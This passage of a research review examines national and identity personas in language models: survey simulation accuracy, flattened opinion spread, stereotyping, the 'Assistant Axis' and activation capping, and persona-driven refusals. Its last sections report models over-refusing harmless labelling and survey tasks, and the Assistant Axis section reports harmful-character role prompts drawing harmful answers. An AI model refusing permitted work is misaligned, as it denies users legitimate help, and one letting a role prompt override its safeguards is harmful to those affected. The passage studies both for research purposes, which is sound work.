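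In the main experiment, models with national personas named the country that came to mind for adjectives such as "peaceful" or "filthy". They mentioned a region much more often when the persona came from it, but the persona's nationality had less effect on which countries they associated with positive adjectives. These associations broadly favored the West: across all the personas, only 30–44% of the mentions of Eastern European countries came with positive adjectives, depending on the model, compared with 53–63% for Western European and other Western countries.

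### How much disagreement survives within a country?

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured how well models reproduce disagreement within countries. Each persona described a real World Values Survey participant from one of 12 countries in about 60 words, covering age, religion, trust in strangers and attitude to tradition. The models then answered, as that person, questions that the persona did not cover. The paper divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 would mean the simulated answers varied as much as the real ones.

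| Model | Answers exactly right | Share of human spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.0% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B), trained only to predict text | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 (70B), the same model after its first stage of assistant training | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 (70B), also trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

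GPT-4o was about as accurate as a method that always gives the most common answer to each question, which would be right 52.6% of the time. Most of the loss of spread in answers happened during the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant. The first stage of that training, in which the model learns from examples of good replies, halved the spread but improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

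Further training on survey answers made Tulu 3 the most accurate model in the study, but reduced the spread again. This version kept 70–87% of the human spread in Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria.

Low spread does not prove stereotyping, though. Nobody could work out all of a person's opinions from 60 words, and a forecaster who makes the best single guess for each person will always produce less varied answers than the people themselves. Ziaei's main test produced this kind of guess because it set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its answer, to zero. If the model's probabilities were realistic, drawing answers at random from them should restore the missing variety. For the two models that Ziaei tested, both trained on survey answers, the ratios barely rose, from 0.50 to 0.51 and from 0.62 to 0.65. These models therefore gave much too high a probability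 to their top answers for each person.

More biographical detail may not help either. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) gave two small open models, Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Llama 3.1 (8B), profiles of real European Social Survey participants from 30 countries. When the profiles contained only gender, age and birth year, Qwen's country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03 across 42 questions. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further details, such as education, income and political views, did not consistently improve it. Within countries, the models' answers for individual participants had almost no relation to the participants' own answers.

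Wang concludes that the country's name supplies a single assumption about the nation, which the other details do not change. We cannot tell from agreement with national averages whether that assumption is accurate or a stereotype. Wang points to earlier research in which people's beliefs about national character agreed with one another but not with measured personality. A model trained on what people write could easily learn the shared belief instead of the facts.

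Some errors that look like ignorance about a country come from how the prompt describes the answer scale. When Wang's prompts gave only a numerical scale, the models ranked countries backwards on some questions. This stopped when the prompts said in words what the two ends of the scale meant.

### Stereotypes in free text

Multiple-choice surveys cannot show how a persona talks about itself. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected written answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities of race, gender, age and disability. Some participants wrote as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then asked four models, including GPT-4, to "speak from the perspective of" each identity, and checked whether the models' answers were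 closer to those of group members or to the outsiders' imitations.

The comparison used six measures of similarity for each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per group. When asked what it is like to have the identity, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration, GPT-4's persona with impaired vision mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Differences between groups were minimal on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

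The likely cause is that text on the web rarely states who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" appears largely in writing about blind people, much of it by sighted people, and a model given this persona will draw on that writing. The same should apply to nationalities, particularly in English, where outsiders presumably write much of the text about Jordanians, for example. The study included no national personas, so this is an extrapolation.

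The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three in 100 attempts. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

An earlier paper, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), tests for caricature in text without using human data. GPT-4 wrote three sets of online comments: as a persona on a topic, as "a person" on the same topic, and as the persona on no particular topic. The researchers first checked whether a classifier could tell the persona's on-topic comments from those of "a person". They then scored the persona's on-topic comments from 0 (wording typical of the topic) to 1 (wording typical of the persona). A non-binary persona that responds to a prompt about computers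 by writing mainly about LGBTQ+ activism would score high.

Comments by non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores on average. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions, which is a reason to ask personas specific questions. The persona of a woman scored low even though its comments included praise for a vacuum cleaner that had made cleaning easier, so a text can repeat a stereotype without counting as a caricature on this test. The test also cannot show whether the personas exaggerate compared with real people, who may mention their identity just as often.

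### Personas built from survey answers

If a country's name evokes a stereotype, one remedy is to describe people's actual values instead. Abels and colleagues took participants' answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, turned each answer into a sentence about the person, and asked 12 models to answer other World Values Survey questions as that person. The table gives the average error in the simulated country averages, as a fraction of the response scale. The Iceland and Ghana columns average over all the models.

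| Persona | All models, ten countries | GPT-5.4, ten countries | Iceland | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical human | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.125 | 0.210 |
| A typical person from the country | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.174 |
| Individuals described by demographics | 0.138 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.175 |
| Individuals described by values | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.121 |

Naming the country reduced the average error by only 6% and made the results for Iceland worse. The value personas reduced it by 34%, and some of the largest gains were in countries that the models otherwise represented badly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to these personas made only a modest difference.

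The wording of the sentences also mattered. Abels and colleagues had a language model write them, and the results were better when they told it to guard against broader inferences, such as that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative in general. Without that precaution, the models apparently inferred the person's other views from a stereotype.

However, much of the improvement comes from the survey data. The method requires answers from real people in the country, so it can extend a survey but cannot replace one. Abels and colleagues compared it only with other prompts, so their results do not show whether a conventional statistical model, given the same ten answers, would predict the remaining answers just as well.

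Value personas also varied less than real people did, as Ziaei's did. Simply raising the temperature is a poor remedy, because it moves the average as well as widening the spread. Suppose a model gives the four options of a scale probabilities of 90%, 8%, 1% and 1%, for an average of 1.13. At a temperature of 3, these become about 53%, 24%, 12% and 12%, and the average rises to 1.83. Abels and colleagues therefore adjust each probability pₖ to

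qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(βrₖ),

where T is the temperature, rₖ is the number of the option, and β takes whatever value restores the original average. This brought the spread much closer to that of real people, but choosing T again requires human answers, in this case to other questions.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single persona moves a model too far. The study used four personas per country, three for different age groups and one for the country as a whole, all based on World Values Survey data. Its method averages how strongly each persona favours an option and accounts for the method's own earlier decisions for the same country. The researchers tested it on dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash, comparing the models' answers with the real preferences of 20 countries. The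 method reduced the distance between the two by 10–24% for six of seven open models, and by 3% for the smallest. Giving the models a paragraph describing the country's values barely changed their answers.

Survey-based descriptions can also create unrealistic populations. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) generated one persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations of ten cultural traits, so combinations that are rare in real people were as common as typical ones. They compared the personas' answers with those of real people grouped by continent, education and urban or rural residence. Overall agreement was about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but fewer than 60% of the comparisons on individual questions met their stricter standard.

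Changing the questions may also help. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) replaced general statements such as "I talk a lot" with everyday situations from six countries, such as how a Brazilian footballer wins back teammates' trust after missing a crucial shot. With these questions, three small models, including GPT-4o mini, came 12–34% closer to the countries' real personality scores in multiple choice and 4–17% closer in free text. However, the Saudi benchmark came from only 98 people.

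### When is a national average enough?

Some uses of a persona don't require realistic individuals. A self-driving car or a content filter has to make one decision in each case, so Dao-Sy and colleagues treat a country's overall preference as the target. A researcher who wants to know which European countries are most sceptical of immigration mainly needs the countries' averages to be in the right order. Leaving out disagreement within a country does no harm here if the averages are still correct.

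That condition often fails on questions with two options, where the average is the share of people who choose one of them. A persona that turns 57% support into 100% omits the minority view and also gets the average badly wrong. On longer scales, a model can stay closer to the average by choosing the middle of a country's range every time.

Even where averages suffice, a persona may not be the best way to estimate them. Wang also predicted each country's answers from the average of neighbouring countries, without a language model. This was more accurate than every persona prompt in the study and ranked the countries about as well. Personas still have an advantage on questions that no survey has asked in the neighbouring countries. But Wang recommends using personas only for exploratory rankings, after checking each question against human data, and new questions have no such data.

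Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept simulated people more readily when they supplement real participants, as in a pilot study, or when the aim is to collect a wide range of ideas. Identity labels seem unnecessary for getting that range, since random biographies with details such as a pet's name or a favourite meal usually produced more variety than race, gender or age did.

Cheng and colleagues object that researchers interested only in groups still need to understand the individuals in them, because averages can hide minority opinions. This objection is strongest when the goal is to predict how people will react to a policy. A government that tests a proposal on simulated Nigerians needs to know how many people would oppose it and why, which it cannot learn from personas that nearly all give the same answer.

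## Does a persona change the model's values or only its answers in role?

A persona can change a model's conduct as well as its wording, but researchers have mostly shown this with invented characters rather than nationalities or religions. Survey answers cannot settle whether a cultural persona changes a model's values, because a model that recites what it associates with Saudi Arabia could give the same answers as one that reasons from Saudi values throughout a conversation. The two might differ when applying those values, such as in advising a user.

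### Two accounts of a persona

On one account, the model plays a character but keeps the values it acquired in training, much as an actor can play a murderer. The idea of role-play comes from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, but they do not claim that the model keeps its own values behind the character. They argue that a model that has only learned to predict text, before any training as an assistant, has no "true authentic voice" behind its characters.

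A model does not commit to one character, which they illustrate with a game of 20 questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one. The actor account therefore also has to claim that assistant training gives a model values that stay the same when its character changes.

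*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival account, in which a model has no single set of values, only many perspectives, and the prompt selects one. These perspectives aren't limited to characters, since even a log file or a piece of code has one. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 two value questionnaires, one of them Hofstede's, in contexts unrelated to values. A chat about jokes made its answers more indulgent than a chat about grammar did. Putting the questions into C++ code lowered its scores for benevolence. The opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on different music genres shifted four of Hofstede's six scores.

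This shows that GPT-3.5's answers were unstable, but not that it had no default values. The model always gave its most likely answer, and the 50 repetitions of each questionnaire differed only in the order of the options, so even a small shift could be statistically significant. Kovač and colleagues do say that the shifts were larger than those years of development produce in people. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) gives a similar account, treating cultural patterns in a model's output as regularities of behaviour rather than beliefs.

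*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) combines parts of both accounts. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the trained values belong to the Assistant rather than to the model as a whole. The Assistant could then play a Saudi persona while keeping its own values, or the persona could replace the Assistant. The persona selection model leaves open whether models will stay this character-like as developers use more reinforcement learning.

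Suppose a Saudi persona has said that divorce is never justifiable. A user then describes an unhappy marriage and asks the persona what to do.

| | Trained values stay in place | Context selects a perspective |
|---|---|---|
| The advice | Saudi in tone, but close to the model's usual advice | Fits whatever perspective the whole prompt suggests, strict or lenient |
| The same request after unrelated text | Much the same advice | Possibly different advice, in a direction that is hard to predict |
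| The user says the problem is real and drops the role | The usual advice returns | The usual advice returns only if the new wording suggests it |

A single piece of lenient advice would fit both accounts, because on the second account the user's request is part of the context and resembles text in which a counsellor replies. Strict advice is just as ambiguous, because a model with intact values might treat the exchange as fiction. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher would have to vary the surrounding text and see whether the advice stays much the same.

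Lenient divorce advice from a model with a Saudi persona would not show that the model had left its role, because a real Saudi who disapproves of divorce might still tell a friend to leave a violent husband. Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted what they prioritized in concrete situations, so the model's advice should be compared with advice from real Saudis.

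### The Assistant's place among other characters

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to locate it inside the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Assistant Axis* with three open models, Gemma 2 (27B), Qwen 3 (32B) and Llama 3.3 (70B). They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles and combined each prompt with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role.

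While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be treated as a point in space. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role, and did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. They then defined

Assistant Axis = average for the default Assistant − average for all fully played roles.

A reply's position along this axis shows how Assistant-like the model's internal state is. The axis closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most, which the researchers found separately. Evaluators, reviewers, analysts and consultants lie near the Assistant, while tricksters, bards, hermits and ghosts lie far from it.

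Next, the researchers used 1,100 prompts that told a model to be a harmful character and then asked a matching question. Depending on the model, 65.3–88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the model got the question without the role. To hold a model near the Assistant, they changed its activations h as it wrote:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum position close to the Assistant's average. If τ is 5 and the activations are at 2, the formula moves them up to 5. If they are already at 7, it leaves them alone.

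This "activation capping" reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, the two models tested. Because the starting rates were so high, the models would still give harmful answers to more than a quarter of the prompts. They showed no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and picked the one with the best trade-off between harm reduction and benchmark performance, so these results may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

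None of the four benchmarks measures how well a model plays a role, but one example suggests that capping can change what a model does without removing the role. Qwen, told to be a broker of inside information, supplied unethical information when it was not capped. When capped, it still played the broker but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The actor account predicts this capped behavior, but Qwen's trained values held in the role only when the researchers kept it close to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant.

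### Does this apply to a Saudi persona?

Applying these results to cultural personas is an inference, because none of Lu and colleagues' example roles is a nationality or a named religion. The closest are general religious types such as prophet, pilgrim, evangelist and zealot. Prophet is among the roles farthest from the Assistant in Gemma, and zealot is among the least similar to it in Gemma and Llama. But these are dramatic figures, and an ordinary Catholic accountant might be much closer to the Assistant.

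A religious persona may start farther from the Assistant than a national one, though nobody has measured this. Some evidence comes from two models without assistant training. When researchers steered these models towards the Assistant and had them complete "My job is to", the models described supportive professional roles more often and spiritual or religious purposes less often.

When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that a Chinese laboratory had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. This case hints at a link between claiming a nationality and leaving the Assistant, but it does not show that assigning a nationality moves a model away from the Assistant.

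A persona's distance from the Assistant is a weak indicator of its values. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Across all roles, distance was moderately correlated with harmful answers to a later question (0.39–0.52). A persona far from the Assistant can more easily behave badly, but whether it does depends on its content.

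The user's request also matters. In long conversations without an assigned role, the content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. Practical questions kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures drew them away. After several requests for explanations, the uncapped broker drifted back to the Assistant's range and refused about half the time when asked how to get a fake passport. A Saudi persona might therefore give the Assistant's usual help when asked which documents a divorce requires, but respond more in character when a user shares their feelings. Personas also tend to fade over long conversations even when the user's requests don't draw the model back to the Assistant.

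Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, offer evidence that a persona is a general way of answering rather than a stock of memorised replies. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to forget its replies as an impolite character. With one method, the share of that text the researchers could extract fell from 0.219 to 0.042, but the model stayed almost as rude. Its score for dropping the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Li and colleagues also distinguish enacting a persona from knowing about it. By the same logic, a model could describe Saudi views on divorce accurately whether or not it can answer from them. Their five personas are all traits, such as impoliteness and sycophancy, so this too is only indirect evidence about cultural personas.

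### Judging a situation in role

A persona might affect a model's behavior in three ways. The model can state a view, such as that divorce is unjustifiable. It can judge a situation in role, such as whether a family should accept a daughter's divorce. It can also act on the view, by steering a real user away from divorce or declining to help with the paperwork. Most studies of cultural personas test only the views the model states.

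Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tested the second in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They turned the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law, half of them for testing. In one dilemma, they ask whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, instead of asking how important religion is. The model must choose A or B, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each letter instead of using a written reply.

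All three models, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters each, made choices in the dilemmas that were more secular and closer to self-expression values than their answers to direct survey questions. Part of the gap comes from refusals and noncommittal answers in the survey. Llama 3.2 declined to answer 10% of the direct questions when the prompt named a country and 30% when the prompt described the person in detail, and 40% of Qwen 3's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10.

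The researchers then tried to bring the models' choices closer to those of people in Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The table gives each model's distance from India on the map.

| Model | No persona | Country named | Detailed persona | Detailed persona and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |

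Naming the country produced a significant improvement in only one of the 12 combinations of model and country, Gemma playing a Dane. For Llama, neither the country's name nor the detailed persona produced a significant improvement for any country. Dang and colleagues call Llama rigid, but it also had less room to improve. With the detailed persona, it was still the closest of the three models to India.

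The failure of the detailed persona is more informative than the failure of the country's name, because the detailed persona gave the model the typical national answers to the same ten survey questions. The Indian persona, for example, considers God very important and abortion rarely justifiable. A model that applied these views in its decisions should have given results close to India's, and none did. This is the most direct evidence so far that a cultural persona's stated views can fail to affect its judgements.

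This result calls for some caution because models this small may simply be bad at applying a long description to a new case. One item in the descriptions also looks reversed, since the Danish persona is "Not very happy" and the Mexican one "Not at all happy", although surveys usually find both populations among the happier ones.

People's survey answers are not fully consistent with their choices in dilemmas either. Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese participants both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, and the two sets of answers were significantly correlated for only six of the ten topics. For one of those six, trust, the correlation was negative. Some of the gap between a model's survey answers and its choices may therefore arise because the dilemmas measure something different from the survey questions.

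The last column of the table shows the effect of also changing the model's activations. For each of the dilemmas set aside for this purpose, the researchers recorded the activations with the secular option and with the traditional one. They averaged the differences, did the same for survival and self-expression, and added a multiple of the result to the activations while the model answered. Combined with the detailed persona, this brought every model significantly closer to every target country, except that Gemma did not move significantly closer to Denmark.

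Steering can therefore change the models' judgements even where a prompt barely does. But the researchers chose the strength of steering for each country by checking which one brought the model closest to that country's real position, so the result does not reveal hidden Indian values in the model. Without a persona, steering a model along one axis of the map also moved it 72–81% as far along the other, so trying to make a model more religious could also make it less trusting. The two axes are correlated among real countries too (0.47), so some of this may reflect how values go together in the training text. With the persona and steering combined, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60.8% to 53.6% for Gemma, from 73.4% to 70.0% for Qwen and from 58.5% to 57.5% for Llama.

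### A null result on emotions

Another way to test how deeply a persona affects a model is to check whether it changes how the model organises concepts that the persona prompt does not mention. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) does this for emotions. The researchers wrote 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions. 72 Americans and eight models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek R1, rated each situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took.

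Each emotion then becomes a cloud of points, one per situation. The main measure is

separation ratio = average distance between emotions / average distance within an emotion.

All eight models had higher ratios than people did. For example, they treated different cases of guilt as more alike, and guilt and anger as more distinct. In every model, this structure was "essentially identical" with and without a national persona. Personality personas, such as a neurotic one, lowered the ratio, so the measure responds to some prompts.

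This result is consistent with the actor account, in which national personas change little beyond the surface, but it doesn't rule out a change in the model's views. The ratio measures only the spacing of the emotions. If a Japanese persona rated every situation one point less pleasant than the default, the model's view of every situation would have changed, but the ratio would stay the same because all the points would move together.

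The design also left little room for nationality to affect the ratings, because the researchers removed cultural references from the situations. They had no participants from other countries to show how much the structure should change. The structure is also a poor stand-in for the values that assistant training instils. In Olmo 3 (7B), a model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the sharp boundaries between emotions appeared before that training began, and the later stages barely changed them. The study relied on the models' own ratings and did not examine activations, so it cannot show whether a national persona leaves a model's internal state unchanged.

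### Acting on the view

Dozens of experiments have tested the views a model voices under a cultural persona, but only a few have tested how it judges in role, chiefly the dilemmas of Dang and colleagues and the car-crash choices of Dao-Sy and colleagues. In both, the model picks between two options in a story, and its choice has no consequences. The studies that come closest to measuring conduct leave out either the culture or the persona. Lu and colleagues measured whether models gave harmful help, but the roles they assigned were characters such as extremists, not cultural personas. Jeripity Venkata measured advice on personal dilemmas, but told the model where the user came from and did not ask it to play anyone.

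None of these experiments tests a cultural persona in all three steps. A test could ask a Saudi persona about divorce in a survey, then in a dilemma, and then in a user's request for help, and check whether its answers agree with one another more closely than those of real Saudis do. The last step would be the hardest to score, because good advice to an unhappy spouse depends on details that a survey question leaves out.

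Within a single conversation, the distinction between values and role-play seems to make no difference to the user, who gets the same advice either way. Shanahan and colleagues similarly concede that the line between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once a model's words affect the world. But the distinction matters for predicting what a model will do. A developer who knows that the trained values persist can expect them to return when the stakes rise. If the developer knows only that the prompt selects a perspective, each prompt has to be tested separately. Refusals are easier to test than advice, since a model's default response to a clearly harmful request is known in advance.

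## Do personas make models refuse harmless requests?

Personas sometimes make models refuse harmless requests, mainly in older open models and on tasks that touch on sensitive subjects. The model and the task affect refusals more than the persona's identity does. On value surveys, however, a persona tends to reduce refusals. Most of the evidence concerns race, gender and religion rather than nationality.

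*Divine LLaMAs* (2024) gave models religious personas and asked them to attribute emotions. Llama 2 models refused more often for some religions than for others, but a single task cannot show how much the personas contribute to refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) built on this study by testing identity alongside other possible causes of refusal.

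The newer experiment used 15 identities, covering five genders, three races, able-bodied and physically disabled people, and Jewish, Christian, Muslim, atheist and "religious" people. Each prompt asked how such a person would label a text. In one task, the label was for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other two, it was for how polite or how offensive a text is. The researchers combined three wordings of the question with three degrees of strictness to make nine phrasings. The strictest versions told the model to pick one of the options and give only the label.

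With 15 identities and nine phrasings, each text has 135 possible prompts. Testing all of them on the 12,701 texts would have taken about 1.7 million prompts per model, so the researchers drew ten random combinations for each text, for a total of 127,010. Each identity still appeared about 2,000 times in the logic task and over 3,000 times in each of the other tasks, so large differences between identities are unlikely to be due to chance.

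The table shows the percentage of prompts that eight of the 16 models refused.

| Model | Logic | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 12.56 | 35.69 | 87.36 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.06 | 1.59 | 23.45 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 0.15 | 11.86 | 17.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.05 | 7.71 | 13.18 |
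| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0 | 2.02 | 3.80 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.37 | 5.64 | 14.68 |

The two Llama 2 models, from 2023, account for most of the average. Without them, the average for offensiveness falls from 14.68% to about 5%, and the median across all 16 models is about 2%. Refusals became rarer in newer Llama and Qwen models but more common from Gemma to Gemma 2. None of the models is from 2025 or 2026.

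The researchers also ran the offensiveness task without assigning the models an identity. Llama 2 (13B) refused about 75% of those prompts, so most of its refusals had little to do with personas. Qwen 1.5 (32B) refused none without an identity and 17% with one, and Gemma 2 (9B)'s refusal rate rose from 0.03% to 13%.

### Which identities led to refusals?

Averaged over models and tasks, refusal rates ranged from 4.24% for the able-bodied persona to 14.67% for the Black persona. The White persona had the second-highest rate, at 12.34%, so social disadvantage alone does not explain the differences. Among the personas defined by religion, the rate was 8.33% for the Muslim persona, 5.62% for the Christian and 4.49% for the atheist.

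To separate the effect of identity from that of other factors, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of refusal with the others held constant. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal, and a coefficient of β multiplies them by e^β. The baseline identity is atheist, and the baseline task is the logic task.

| Change | Coefficient | Odds of refusal multiplied by |
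|---|---|---|
| Atheist to Christian | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| Atheist to Jewish | 1.08 | 2.9 |
| Atheist to Muslim | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Atheist to Black | 2.62 | 14 |
| Logic to offensiveness | 4.16 | 64 |

Multiplying the odds by 3.7 raises a refusal rate of 1% to 3.6%, and a rate of 50% to 79%. A Muslim identity therefore makes little difference in a model that almost never refuses, but can add many refusals in a model that already refuses often.

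The factors also differ in how far they typically move the refusal rate from its overall average. Going by the published rates, the model moves it by about 10 percentage points, the task by 5 and the identity by about 2. The researchers' own measure, based on the Wasserstein distance, ranks these three in the same order and puts phrasing last.

The identities that led to refusals also differed between models. The Llama models that refused most did so mainly for Black and White identities, while Qwen 1.5 (32B) did so mainly for transgender and non-binary ones.

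### Were they all refusals?

Some of these refusals may be answers. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with any phrase on a list, which included "no," and "no." alongside "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". A model given a typical prompt, such as "Would a Muslim person classify the following text as offensive or not offensive?", could reasonably reply, "No, a Muslim person would probably not find this offensive," and that would count as a refusal.

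Several patterns in the results fit this explanation. Two of the three phrasings without strict instructions are yes-or-no questions like the one above. The third has the form "A Muslim person would label this text as offensive or not offensive?", which is less likely to get a reply beginning with "No". In the regression, the odds of refusal were three to five times as high for the yes-or-no questions.

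Qwen 1.5 (32B) and Gemma 2 (9B) produced almost all their refusals on the offensiveness task when the prompt didn't strictly require them to answer with only a label. A label-only answer leaves no room for an opening "No". The two models almost never refused when they weren't given an identity, but those prompts were commands, such as "Classify the following text as...", and "No, ..." is not a natural way to begin an answer to a command.

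The count may still be right despite these patterns. Open questions also give a model more room to object, and "No, a person's race does not determine what offends them" would be a real objection that starts with "No". Reading a few hundred replies would probably show whether the count is right, but the researchers did not check the labels by hand. They expect the true refusal rates to be slightly higher than reported because phrase matching misses some refusals. Answers miscounted as refusals would instead make the true rates lower than reported.

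The problem can't explain the results for Llama 2 (13B), which refused 74% of the offensiveness prompts that lacked strict instructions and, judging by its overall rate, about 94% of those that had them.

Another weakness of the comparison with and without an identity is that adding the identity also turned a command into a question about what members of a group think. A better baseline would be "Would a person classify...", much like the request for the perspective of "a human" in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. The prompts also ask for predictions without assigning a role, so they are not strictly persona prompts in the sense used here.

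It is also debatable whether every refusal in this study was a false refusal. Labelling a text is harmless, but a model that won't say what a Black person finds offensive may be declining to generalise about Black people. The logic task is a clearer test of false refusal, because race and religion don't affect whether one sentence follows from another. Apart from the two Llama 2 models, no model refused more than 0.15% of its prompts in that task.

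### Refusals in role

In *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) assigned four models 36 personas, such as a doctor or an old person, using instructions like "Adopt the identity of". They asked the models whether certain behaviour was socially acceptable in a given country or region. Although the questions were about culture, none of the personas was a nationality or a religion.

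Refusals were rare. GPT-4o mini never refused, and the highest count was 53, for Gemma 2 (27B) as a transgender man. If Gemma 2 was given each of the 36,000 statements in the larger dataset only once as that persona, it refused about 0.15% of them. It refused 42 times as a Black person, 24 times as a White person and 12 times as a thin person. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that models refuse more often for less socially desirable personas, but the count for the White persona does not fit that pattern very well.

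The wording of the replies is more informative than the counts. In some, the model objected to the persona itself, saying for example that the request "relies on harmful stereotypes about race and cultural understanding". Another reply was "I can't answer that. I don't know much about fancy stuff like traditions". This counted as a refusal, but it reads more like a model playing someone ignorant of etiquette. If so, the model adopted the persona, and the problem is that it stereotyped the person it was playing.

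A third reply began, "As a transgender man, I don't have personal opinions or knowledge about". It combines the role with a disclaimer that makes sense only for an AI, as though the persona had partly replaced the Assistant but not fully.

### An abortion survey with uneven refusals

Refusals were far more common in a simulated survey about abortion. In *Can AI Understand What We Cannot Say?*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) created personas of 627 American women who had had abortions, with the same mix of ages, races and other demographic traits as in a real survey. The models then answered questions about shame, secrecy and fear of judgement. Only Llama 3.1 (8B) refused, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 (70B) never did.

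Each persona took the survey three times. Llama refused about 9% of the attempts, and it refused 17.1% of the personas at least once. The table breaks down the 17.1% figure by group.

| Trait | Share of personas with at least one refusal |
|---|---|
| Race | White 8.1%, Hispanic 13.1%, Black 17.6%, Asian or Pacific Islander 25.0%, other 75.0% |
| Education | Less than high school 61.2%, high school 34.8%, some college 4.2%, college degree 17.3% |
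| Age | 15–18: 60.0%, 19–24: 6.6%, 25–29: 14.7%, 30–39: 15.2%, 40 and over: 34.2% |
| Religiosity | Not at all 24.0%, somewhat 7.8%, very 42.6% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training that makes the model react most strongly to signs of social vulnerability, such as youth, little education and being non-White. This explanation fits the highest refusal rates but not all the others. Llama refused college graduates about four times as often as women with some college, and women who were not religious at all about three times as often as somewhat religious women. For every trait in the table, the most common group in the sample had the lowest refusal rate, so Llama may have reacted to unusual profiles in general, not only to vulnerable ones.

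The 75% figure is also weak evidence of a reaction to race. It covers only 40 personas, and the prompt template inserts the category name, so the instruction apparently read "You are a Other woman in the US". The effects of age and education are also hard to separate, because at least 28 of the 35 teenage personas had no college education. Llama wrote in some refusals that the request involved a minor. A developer might well want a model to be cautious in such cases, even though the survey is harmless.

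Whatever the cause, refusals like these distort a simulated survey. The researchers had to drop 17 personas that never produced a valid answer. If the missing personas are mostly young, very religious or poorly educated, the remaining sample no longer matches the population it was built to represent.

### When a role produces more answers

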